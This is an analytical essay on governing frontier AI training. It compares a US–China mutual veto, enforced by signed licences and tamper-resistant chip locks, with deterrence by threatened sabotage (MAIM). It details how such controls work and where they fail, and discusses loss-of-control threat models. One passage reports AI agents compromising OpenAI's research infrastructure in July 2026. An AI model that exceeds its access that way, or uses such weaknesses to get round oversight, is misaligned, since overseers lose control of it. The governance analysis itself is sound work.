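# Mutual Vetoes on AI Training Compared with Deterrence by Threatened Sabotage

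## Two ways for rival states to restrain each other's AI projects

Under a mutual veto on AI training, two rival states agree that the largest training runs in either country may proceed only while both states authorize them. Deterrence by threatened sabotage needs no agreement. Each state signals to the other that it will disable an AI project it finds intolerable. The rivals here are the United States and China, and neither government has publicly declared either arrangement. Threatened sabotage has a published theory and a name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whereas the mutual veto is a reconstruction from parts of several proposals.

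### What a large training run is

Modern AI models are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During a training run, the developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts the next word, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Later stages use a similar loop, with problems that have checkable answers instead of plain text. The run produces a file of parameters, and whoever holds the file can copy it and use it on far fewer chips than training required. A rival who wants to stop the model therefore has the most reason to act before the file exists.

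Engineers give the size of a run as its number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each one a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for every parameter and every token of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a model of 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens that gives

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

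Suppose one AI chip keeps up 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Alone it would need about 2,850 years. Twenty thousand such chips, working together without loss, would need 52 days. (These are round figures for illustration, and the largest runs are bigger.)

Ordinary processors are unsuitable for AI training because they handle only a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip handles many thousands. The chips also have to pool their results at every step, so developers usually put them in a few large sites with fast cabling, heavy cooling and a power supply of tens of megawatts or more. The industry calls both this hardware and the amount of calculation it performs "compute".

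A large run therefore depends on physical equipment that a state can count, guard or attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, compares AI chips with uranium, which gave the states that secured it the power to negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. The comparison is imperfect because weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, while the chips that train a frontier model can also recommend films or screen for new drugs. Counting chips therefore doesn't reveal what they are being used for.

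### Why a state might fear a rival's run

Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival's training run produces one and the rival keeps control of it, they think the rival might gain one of two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear weapons still deterred a nuclear attack, for example by using a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel the nuclear deterrent, perhaps because AI had learned to find submarines and mobile missile launchers or had made missile defence work. Their argument does not depend on any one of these capabilities, because they think superintelligence would speed up all later military research.

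If the rival loses control of an AI system, that system endangers every state, including the one that built it. This worry is greatest for an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, because people would have the least time to notice and correct a fault. Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, returned to this fear in an essay of 22 November 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over systems a thousand times smarter than people.

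The superweapons are conjecture, and Hendrycks and colleagues present them as possibilities. But a state can act on a fear that later turns out to be groundless, and they offer some historical evidence for this. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Because neither attack took place, the two cases are better evidence that a rival's breakthrough tempts people to strike first than that governments give in to the temptation.

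A government's reasons for accepting a mutual veto depend on which of the two fears it holds. If it fears only domination, it wants to stop its rival's training runs and continue its own, so it would accept a veto over its own runs only in exchange for a veto over its rival's. If it fears loss of control, it also has some reason to distrust its own largest runs, so a rule that binds both sides has some value to it beyond restraining its rival.

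### The same aim, with and without consent

Hendrycks and colleagues name four tools states could use to watch and stop one another's projects. These can be sorted in a table by purpose and by whether the rival has agreed to them.

| | Without the rival's consent | With the rival's consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning about a project** | Espionage | Verification: agreed means by which one state checks that another is keeping its commitments |
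| **Stopping a project** | Sabotage: disabling or degrading the project by covert, cyber or physical means | Joint off-switch: an agreed mechanism for halting a run already under way |

MAIM relies mainly on the left-hand column, and a mutual veto relies mainly on the right. Both schemes require a state to have some way of finding out what its rival is training and some way of stopping it, and both aim to prevent any run from being completed over the other state's firm objection. They differ in whether the rival consents to being monitored and stopped.

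Under a mutual veto, a company in California that plans a training run above the agreed size needs authorization from both Washington and Beijing. Each government holds a key, meaning the cryptographic power to authorize a run or withhold authorization, for instance by issuing or refusing signed, time-limited licences for the chips. If Beijing declines, the run does not start. Under MAIM, the company needs no foreign government's permission. But Chinese intelligence may learn of the run, and if Beijing judges it intolerable, China may sabotage it, by means ranging from secretly corrupting the calculations to a missile strike on the data centre. A Chinese company would face the same from Washington.

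Under a mutual veto, a refusal is an ordinary event that both governments have provided for in advance, whereas sabotage is a hostile act and the victim may retaliate. But a state can prepare sabotage now and on its own, while a veto is of no use to it until its rival has signed an agreement and installed the veto mechanism. Proponents of the veto also argue that giving a rival a key would help prevent any one government or company from gaining unilateral control of frontier AI.

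The two approaches overlap in practice. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate a clear escalation ladder (an ordered list of responses, from espionage up to open hostilities), build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into them. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a tame technical problem, but count defining thresholds, signalling intent and adapting verification as AI changes among the hard problems of deterrence. So MAIM relies on a fair amount of cooperation even though it doesn't require consent. Negotiated agreements have also relied on unilateral measures. Under the American–Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, each side used its own spy satellites to check compliance.

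It is harder to say how far MAIM already exists, and *Superintelligence Strategy* gives more than one answer. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture", the summary says that states are approaching such a condition, and the introduction says that a parallel form of deterrence "could emerge". The introduction's claim is the safest because it is the weakest. Rival states plainly have spies and cyber forces. It is a further claim, about what leaders believe, that each state expects the other to use them against a training run and holds back for that reason. Neither government has said so publicly.

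### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act, and there are two classic ways to do it. Deterrence by denial persuades them that the act will fail. For example, a thief leaves a well-locked bicycle alone because he does not expect to be able to steal it. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but attaches a loss to it, as a fine does to speeding.

Nuclear deterrence between the superpowers worked chiefly by punishment. Neither side could stop the other's missiles, but the side that fired first could expect destruction in return. MAIM takes its name from that arrangement, Mutual Assured Destruction, but works mostly by denial. The sabotage comes before the rival has superintelligence and is meant to ensure that the billions spent on the training run are wasted. A state might add punishment, such as trade sanctions or attacks on targets unrelated to AI.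 A strike that destroys a whole data centre combines denial and punishment, because the owner loses both the run and the chips it needed for other work.

A state that deters by denial must be able to find its rival's AI project and break it, and to do so again if the developer restarts from a saved copy. Deterrence by punishment only requires the ability to hurt the rival somewhere, but the rival must believe that the state would really do so.

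A mutual veto also works by denial, because chips cannot run the training without authorization. This holds only for chips covered by the agreement. If a state leaves the agreement or trains on undeclared hardware, withholding a key has no effect, and the other side must again rely on threats.

### Where the two governments stand

So far, the United States and China have mostly just agreed to talk. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover the training of AI models.

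Talks resumed in September 2026, led by the trade negotiators. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. According to a Chinese-language report, 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent wanted the talks to cover dangers to both countries from runaway agents (AI systems that act on their own) and non-state actors, in cyberspace and elsewhere. His list did not include either country's own frontier projects, which a veto or a sabotage threat would target. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

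The summit in Washington then made the plan official. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. Both governments announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" or SI, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses AI. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

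The political scientist Erica Lonergan points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. She prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. In the table, the incident channel sits at the edge of the upper right-hand cell. Information would pass by consent, but each government would decide what to report and the other would have no agreed way to check it. The cell below is empty because neither measure provides for stopping a project by agreement.

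Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI, so the promised November exchange took place at least in that sense. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

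The talks produced little. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. Bessent reported the most specific result, telling the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so a state could honour it fully while training any AI it liked.

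Trump's own view of AI regulation is unclear. After the meeting, he said that both leaders want it, according to a Fox News report relayed by Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and a Chinese veto over American training runs would be very hard to reconcile with that position.

The table leaves out export controls, which the United States also uses to restrain Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in other countries. Export controls slow a rival's projects by limiting their access to compute, without requiring the rival's consent or damaging anything it already has. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according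 to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the dispute was still unresolved when the two leaders parted. Their next meeting was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

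## How a shared key over a training run would work

None of the proposals discussed below sets out a complete two-key system for the United States and China. The version here is a reconstruction that takes most of its legal rules from one group of writers and most of its hardware from another.

The closest proposal to a two-key treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs in writing, but would ban larger runs outright.

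The main source on the locks is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a design study for the British research agency ARIA. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are security devices that would sit beside AI chips, check what the chips are doing and, if programmed to, stop them. Petrie and colleagues mention shared approval of large training runs only briefly, as something states might turn to if milder measures fail to calm a dangerous rivalry.

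*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds ideas on thresholds and chip tracking. Its "Compute Pause Button" is a set of technical and legal controls for halting all training above a limit, which is broader than deciding whether one particular run may go ahead.

### From the chip register to the licence

Suppose that a company in California wants to spend 10²⁷ FLOP on one model, using 100,000 chips.

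Both governments first need a list of the chips that could carry out such a run. Scher and colleagues measure capacity against Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Each government would give a joint technical body the location, type and number of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get the body's approval. The Californian data centre would be hard to miss, since intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth of its size. Smaller hidden clusters would be harder to find.

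A register is of little use if the chips on it have faulty locks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore want oversight to begin at the factory. Representatives of the rival blocs would watch production, and testers would examine a random sample of the finished devices in great detail, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slips in *n* altered devices and the testers sample a fraction *p* of the output, the chance that they draw at least one altered device is

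1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a thousand, the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of detection for a batch of 1,000 altered devices and over 99 per cent for 5,000. A cheat who needed only a handful would probably escape, but a frontier run requires far more chips than that. The formula also assumes that testers recognise an altered device when they inspect it.

The company next declares its run. For runs in the band that needs approval, Scher and colleagues require all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP, before training starts. Engineers often adjust a run during training, so the technical body would also approve a set of small changes in advance.

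American and Chinese officials then check the declaration. In the MIRI draft, they do this at the data centre, where they confirm that the code uses only methods on an agreed list. They are not allowed to remove data or storage devices. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. Verification could also include measuring the site's power use and network traffic, and rerunning parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.

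This is a lot for an American company to show a Chinese official. The secrecy rules for inspectors protect the company only partly, because the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments.

FlexHEGs could reduce what the company has to reveal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the same technology, describes a system of receipts. The security processor beside each AI chip records how much computation went into each intermediate result and passes the record on with the result. The processors follow the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add them up to get the total for the whole run. They can then certify that a model used fewer than, say, 10²⁷ FLOP without disclosing the exact figure or the code. A FLOP total is easier to certify this way than a claim that the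 model is safe, because the processors only have to count operations.

If both governments are satisfied, they sign a licence. Each holds a private key, a long secret number that its computers use to produce a digital signature for a particular document. The chips store the two matching public keys, which let them check a signature but not create one. If someone later raises the FLOP limit in the licence, the signatures no longer match the text and the chips reject the licence.

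The 2024 licences have a narrower purpose. They expire after a set period and specify the oldest version of the control software that a chip may use, so that owners can't avoid new rules by never installing them. But Petrie and colleagues also say their hardware could support a policy requiring an unexpired licence for computations of a certain size. A two-key licence would combine the two ideas. It would identify the approved code and chips, set a maximum FLOP total and an expiry date, and carry both governments' signatures.

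The requirement for several signatures also comes from the 2024 design, in which *k* of *n* authorized parties must approve new control software. That rule is meant to protect chip owners by preventing any one government from imposing a restriction. If the same mathematics is applied to run licences, with *k* and *n* both equal to two, either government can block a run by refusing to sign.

### How the chips enforce the licence

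In the FlexHEG design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, much simpler computer that Petrie and colleagues call a guarantee processor. Instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, so it can encrypt, record or block them. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it may also destroy the AI chip by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses.

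When a licence arrives, the guarantee processor checks both signatures, the chip's identity and the date. It needs its own battery-powered clock, because an owner who could turn the clock back could make a licence last for ever. A counter of the chip's working cycles could replace the clock, but an owner could then save up permitted time by leaving the chip idle. The processor does not need an internet connection, since someone can deliver the licence on a storage device, which matters for data centres that stay offline for security.

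One chip contributes very little to a training run, so the processors also have to coordinate. They can encrypt the traffic between chips so that only those named in the licence can read it, which prevents the company from secretly adding unlicensed ones. In a 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues estimated that encrypting all the traffic between H100s would take about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power.

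When the licence expires, the processors block further training. With a new licence, the company can resume from its last saved copy. But if Beijing withdraws consent after 250 of the 289 days that the example run needs, the company still has a mostly trained model. The governments could limit the model's use through another FlexHEG function, which encrypts its parameters so that only approved devices can decrypt and run it.

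Beijing also has to trust that an American-made processor will enforce a Chinese veto, and Washington has to trust that the mechanism is not a Chinese back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design and manufacture its own processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one would then be useless without a matching one in the other. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure and the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie propose nesting enclosures from different makers. They expect the duplication to raise the cost of security from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

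If either of two paired processors can lock the device by disagreeing, a state that has corrupted its own processor can stop the other state's chips whenever it likes, including chips doing work that needs no licence. The 2024 report notes a similar risk and mentions using three processors that decide by majority. That would prevent one corrupted processor from locking the device, but the two states would need to find a third manufacturer that both trust.

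### Which runs need a licence

The thresholds in these proposals are low compared with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format often used for training. The earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumes about 40 per cent of that speed, which is reasonable because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. At that rate, the Californian cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and quickly reaches the proposed limits.

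| Threshold | Source | Rule above the threshold | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Declaration and approval by both states | About 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Scher and colleagues | Ban | About 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Ban | About 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues, as an example from regulatory proposals | Closer scrutiny | About 2.9 days |

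Al Ramiah and colleagues also give an example threshold for a cluster's speed, 10²⁰ FLOP a second. At maximum speed, 100,000 H100s would fall just short of it. A practical advantage of a speed threshold is that inspectors can apply it to a building before a run starts there.

The MIRI draft contains a two-key rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve a run in writing, and either may refuse or ask for changes. However, the commentary on the same article refers to requiring "reporting but not approval" in this band, so it is unclear how firmly Scher and colleagues hold to the rule.

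The draft ordinarily prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, even if both governments approve. The technical body may make exceptions, including for larger runs, for activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Either government can veto an exception, and this is the closest the draft comes to a mutual veto over large training runs. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, because they want a margin in case better methods make small runs more dangerous. To keep training frontier models under shared control, Washington and Beijing would need a much higher licensing threshold, and MIRI's reasoning would give them little help in choosing one.

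Any fixed limit also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that improved methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the limits regularly, and suggest lowering them when a model reaches a given score on broad ability tests with less computation than earlier models needed. They do not want such tests to replace the FLOP threshold, since people can only test for dangers they have thought of.

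### How long a licence should last

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster's daily output is

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore takes about 289 days. If Beijing withdraws its consent just after signing a licence, the company can continue until that licence expires.

| Length of licence | Most that the company can compute after consent ends | Share of the run |
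|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.3% |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4% |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10% |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 31% |

The 90-day row is close to the three-month interval that Petrie and colleagues give as an example for software updates. That may be often enough for routine changes to the rules, but it is far too slow to stop a run that has alarmed one of the governments. Even in a week, a cluster this size could do about two-thirds of the training for the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

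A state's refusal comes too late to stop the run if the company can finish training under its current licence. With 90-day licences, a state could lose its veto for the last three months of the run, when it might have the best evidence of what the model can do. The governments could avoid this by shortening the licences as the run nears its end, or by limiting each licence to a set number of FLOP.

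The argument for longer licences is that signatures will sometimes fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to the run. An official may be ill or a signing machine may break down. Suppose that licences last one day and each state independently signs on 99 per cent of days. Both sign on 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01 per cent of days, so the expected loss over a run of 289 working days is

289 × 0.0199 ≈ 6 days.

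Six days is about 2 per cent of the run, although the true cost would be higher if restarting the cluster took time.

Weekly licences don't automatically reduce the lost time. If each state still misses one signing in a hundred and every miss leaves the chips idle for a week, there are a seventh as many failures, but each lasts seven times as long, so the expected loss is again about six days. Weekly licences help the company only if the governments renew each one well before it expires, so that they have time to try again after a missed signing.

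For example, the governments could sign every day but make each licence valid for three days. The run would then stop by accident only if three signings in a row failed. On the same assumptions, the chance of that on any given day is 0.0199³, or about eight in a million, and the expected loss over the run falls from six days to a few minutes. But the company could perform up to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a refusal, three times as much as with one-day licences.

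This calculation makes the three-day licence look better than it is, because real failures come in clusters. If one government's signing office closed for ten days, the chips would still sit idle for about a week. A cyberattack could cause the same stoppage deliberately, because disabling the signing system in either Beijing or Washington would eventually halt licensed runs in both countries. Petrie and colleagues list stolen and deleted keys among the failures the design still has to address. Each government could keep a backup key elsewhere, which would make loss less likely but give thieves another target.

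Frequent renewal is also a burden for data centres that keep their computers offline. The 2024 report suggests using data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A licence could then enter the site every day without creating a way for the model to leave.

### Which rules give each state a veto

Requiring both states to sign before a training run starts does not necessarily let either one withdraw its consent later. An off-switch might let one government stop the run alone, or it might require both to agree.

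| Rule | Who can stop a run already under way? | Does each state have a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve once, before the start | Neither, unless the agreement adds an off-switch | Only over the start |
| Both must keep renewing a licence | Either state, by not signing | Yes, until the last licence is issued |
| Either can use an off-switch | Either state, by acting | Yes, as long as the switch works |
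| Both must agree to use an off-switch | The two states together | No; each can keep a run going |
| About 30 per cent of many member states can use an off-switch | Any large enough minority | Only if there are very few members |

The MIRI draft has different rules for starting and stopping a training run. Each government can refuse a medium-sized run before it begins. Once a run has begun, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but either government can veto that body's decisions. The United States could therefore protect an American run that China had come to fear. Remote deactivation of chips has the same weakness, because the decision would belong to an executive council on which the two countries decide by consensus. A surprise inspection of a suspected site also needs consensus, so the suspected state can block it.

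Scher and colleagues mention two stronger arrangements as options for states that worry about others leaving the agreement. In one, American and Chinese officials install "mutual killswitches" with which either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. In the other, new AI chips need continuing approval from several parties. Both options give each state a veto, but they work differently when communication fails. If a cable is cut or an office closes, chips with a kill switch keep running because no order to stop has arrived, while chips that need approval stop because none has arrived. A state that expects its rival to jam or ignore its messages should therefore prefer the approval system, though one more worried about accidental shutdowns may prefer the kill switch.

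Whoever controls a permanent kill switch could use it as a weapon in a trade dispute or at the start of a war, and a hacker who stole the code could use it at any time. Petrie and colleagues keep the self-destruct function of a FlexHEG separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An expired licence is less dangerous because the chips' owner can use them again once both governments sign again.

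The last rule in the table comes from the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a plan to concentrate most frontier compute under an international organization. Member states would share an off-switch that about 30 per cent of them could activate. That threshold is illustrative, and the plan allows for a higher one, even above half. A low threshold makes it hard for a large coalition to shield a dangerous project, while requiring several votes prevents any one state from shutting down projects at will.

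If each member has one vote, the size of the group determines whether one state can veto a run alone. In an agreement between only the United States and China, each state has half the votes and can stop any run. With three members, each has 33 per cent, which is still enough. With four, each has only 25 per cent and needs an ally. In a group of ten, stopping a run takes three votes, so China would need two other states to stop an American run, and three other members could stop one without China's support.

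The same rule can take the form of a licence. If any three of ten members can stop a run, eight of the ten must sign for it to continue. A licence would stop the run while members were still deciding, whereas an off-switch would leave it going. Under either version, Washington and Beijing would gain protection against a rival's misuse of its veto, but lose the certainty they would have under a two-state agreement that their own objection was enough to stop a run.

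### Changing the rules and leaving the agreement

With FlexHEGs, whoever can sign new control software can change the rules on the chips. If updates needed signatures from both the United States and China, neither could lower the threshold or lengthen the licences alone. An update could also change who must sign future updates, so the two states could later admit a third without replacing the hardware.

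Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. After 30 days, the change would need approval from the executive council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Formal amendments to the agreement would also need consensus, and a conference would review the whole arrangement every three years. Thirty days is enough time to respond to a surprising discovery, but one official could also use that time to restrict runs that both governments had been willing to allow.

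If permissions expire, a government can use its power to block new restrictions to demand them as well. Suppose that Beijing wants a lower threshold and Washington refuses. If the chips need freshly signed software every three months, Beijing can also refuse to sign the old rules, bringing chips in both countries closer to a shutdown. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which a chip could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. A dispute between the governments would then hold up frontier training, but hospitals, shops and universities could still use AI on smaller clusters.

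Leaving the agreement raises a similar problem. A state could stop recognizing the other's signature, but the chips would still require it. If the United States left and stopped signing, licensed runs would halt in both countries unless the two governments had already signed software that removed the requirement. They would need to decide before the first licence whether withdrawal unlocks the chips. If it did, a state could escape the veto by announcing its departure, but if the chips stayed locked, the rival would have power over a country that was no longer a party.

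The MIRI draft avoids part of the dilemma by making withdrawal very difficult. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either move its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to foreign sites approved by the council members or make them permanently inoperable. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues justify this difficulty by pointing to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A major power might not join, however, if leaving meant surrendering its AI industry.

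A two-key agreement with milder terms would have to deal with runs during the notice period. The Californian company needs 289 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the notice period is twelve months. If Beijing kept renewing its licences out of habit or goodwill after Washington gave notice, the company could start and finish the run before the United States had formally left. Short licences allow Beijing to stop signing as soon as notice arrives. For the rest of the year, the lock would then have to withstand any attempt to remove it by the host government, which would have physical possession of the chips.

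### The hardware that existed

The components of a FlexHEG were further along in development than the complete device. In August 2024, IBM and Private Machines were selling tamper-responsive devices certified at level 4, the highest level of the American FIPS 140-3 security standard. These devices protect small processors that handle encryption keys. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat, around 700 watts in one of the report's calculations, and needs fast connections to thousands of other chips. The H100 already had circuits for encrypting some of its traffic, but its secure mode at the time supported only single-chip work.

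Petrie and colleagues described an effort to build a FlexHEG prototype from off-the-shelf components for under $5,000 a unit. They meant the prototype to give researchers something to improve on and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. From published research, they judged that the best enclosures were very difficult to get past, but they were unsure whether a state could do it or how much it would have to spend per device. A certificate for a small encryption processor does not resolve that uncertainty for a data centre, where an attacker could repeat a successful method on 100,000 identical chips.

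According to Petrie and colleagues, Nvidia had suggested by April 2025 that its next generation of chips would support secure computing across several chips at once. This would help with encrypted communication between chips, which a FlexHEG needs. But companies wanted secure computing to protect their models and data from thieves, which is a different task from enforcing another government's refusal against the chips' owner.

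Scher and colleagues were more cautious later that year. They relied on an earlier estimate that ideal on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop for use against capable states that might cheat in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress and thought the full development time still lay ahead. Installation would then add perhaps four years if the locks came in new chips, or one to two if they were fitted to existing chips whose locations were already known. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Developments during 2026 could have shortened these times, but the estimates from 2024 and 2025 give no grounds for assuming that a lock able to withstand a state was available by the end of 2026.

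An early agreement could therefore start by relying on inspectors instead of chips. In the MIRI draft, inspectors initially have continuous physical access to the data centres, and chips whose use they can't verify must remain switched off. For the Californian run, an American and a Chinese inspector would work at the site, and each would sign a paper licence every few days. If the Chinese inspector refused, the Americans running the data centre would have to turn off the machines themselves.

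## How deterrence by threatened sabotage would work

MAIM depends on how governments reason about one another, so the case for it rests on what they would fear, notice and do. A mutual veto would instead depend on locks, licences and inspectors.

### The argument for MAIM

Replying to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, went through the reasoning again. It has four premises:

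1. A state with sole control of a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and so would a state that lost control of one.
2. The rivals would recognise the threat while they could still act.
3. They would be able to observe the project and disable it.
4. They would rather sabotage the project than live with the threat.

If these premises are true and the racing state believes them, it expects its rivals to stop its project and has much less reason to start. All four premises are empirical, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

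Nobody can yet test the claim that a sole superintelligence would endanger other states. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that promises of peaceful use would not help, because rivals would not believe them, as Russia would not believe American promises. The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. They cite the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who both expect AI to speed up AI research greatly. Company heads have commercial reasons to make such predictions, but Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires only that a government can't base its security on the hope that the predictions are wrong.

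Critics doubt that rival governments have the foresight to recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services and cyber forces already have the job of spying on rival technology and preparing attacks on it. That is a good reason to expect the preparations, but weaker evidence that a president would understand what the spies had found. Hendrycks and Khoja also simply assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones.

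The claim that states can disable AI projects is the easiest to check because it concerns the present. Frontier data centres hold billions of dollars of hardware and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

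An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was an unplanned, partial test of whether sabotage can disrupt AI development. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it uses AI in its own research, says the company found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. The breach therefore interrupted important work at a leading company. But OpenAI chose to stop, and some of the work resumed under stronger controls, so the episode is better evidence that an intruder can delay a project than that one can end it.

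The premise about willingness is the hardest to check in peacetime. Critics also argue that a racing state has little to fear, since losing a project to sabotage leaves it no worse off than giving the project up.

### Why MAIM might be the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because they expect states to direct their existing spies and cyber forces at AI as it grows more threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that escalation between rational states is unavoidable without cooperation. They think the rash attacks and poor intelligence that critics complain about are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

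The name therefore refers to both a forecast that states will threaten each other's AI projects and a set of proposals for making those threats less dangerous. The forecast could be right even if the proposals failed.

If MAIM is the default, one might expect more signs of it by now. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, asks why no threats or sabotage are visible today beyond export controls. Perhaps no project has been alarming enough yet, the sabotage is secret, or leaders don't believe the argument. Public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

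Abecassis has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined AI race. Players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, as the forecast would suggest. Both sides then continued more slowly. Abecassis had not seen an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he warns that his sample is small.

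### Preemption instead of retaliation

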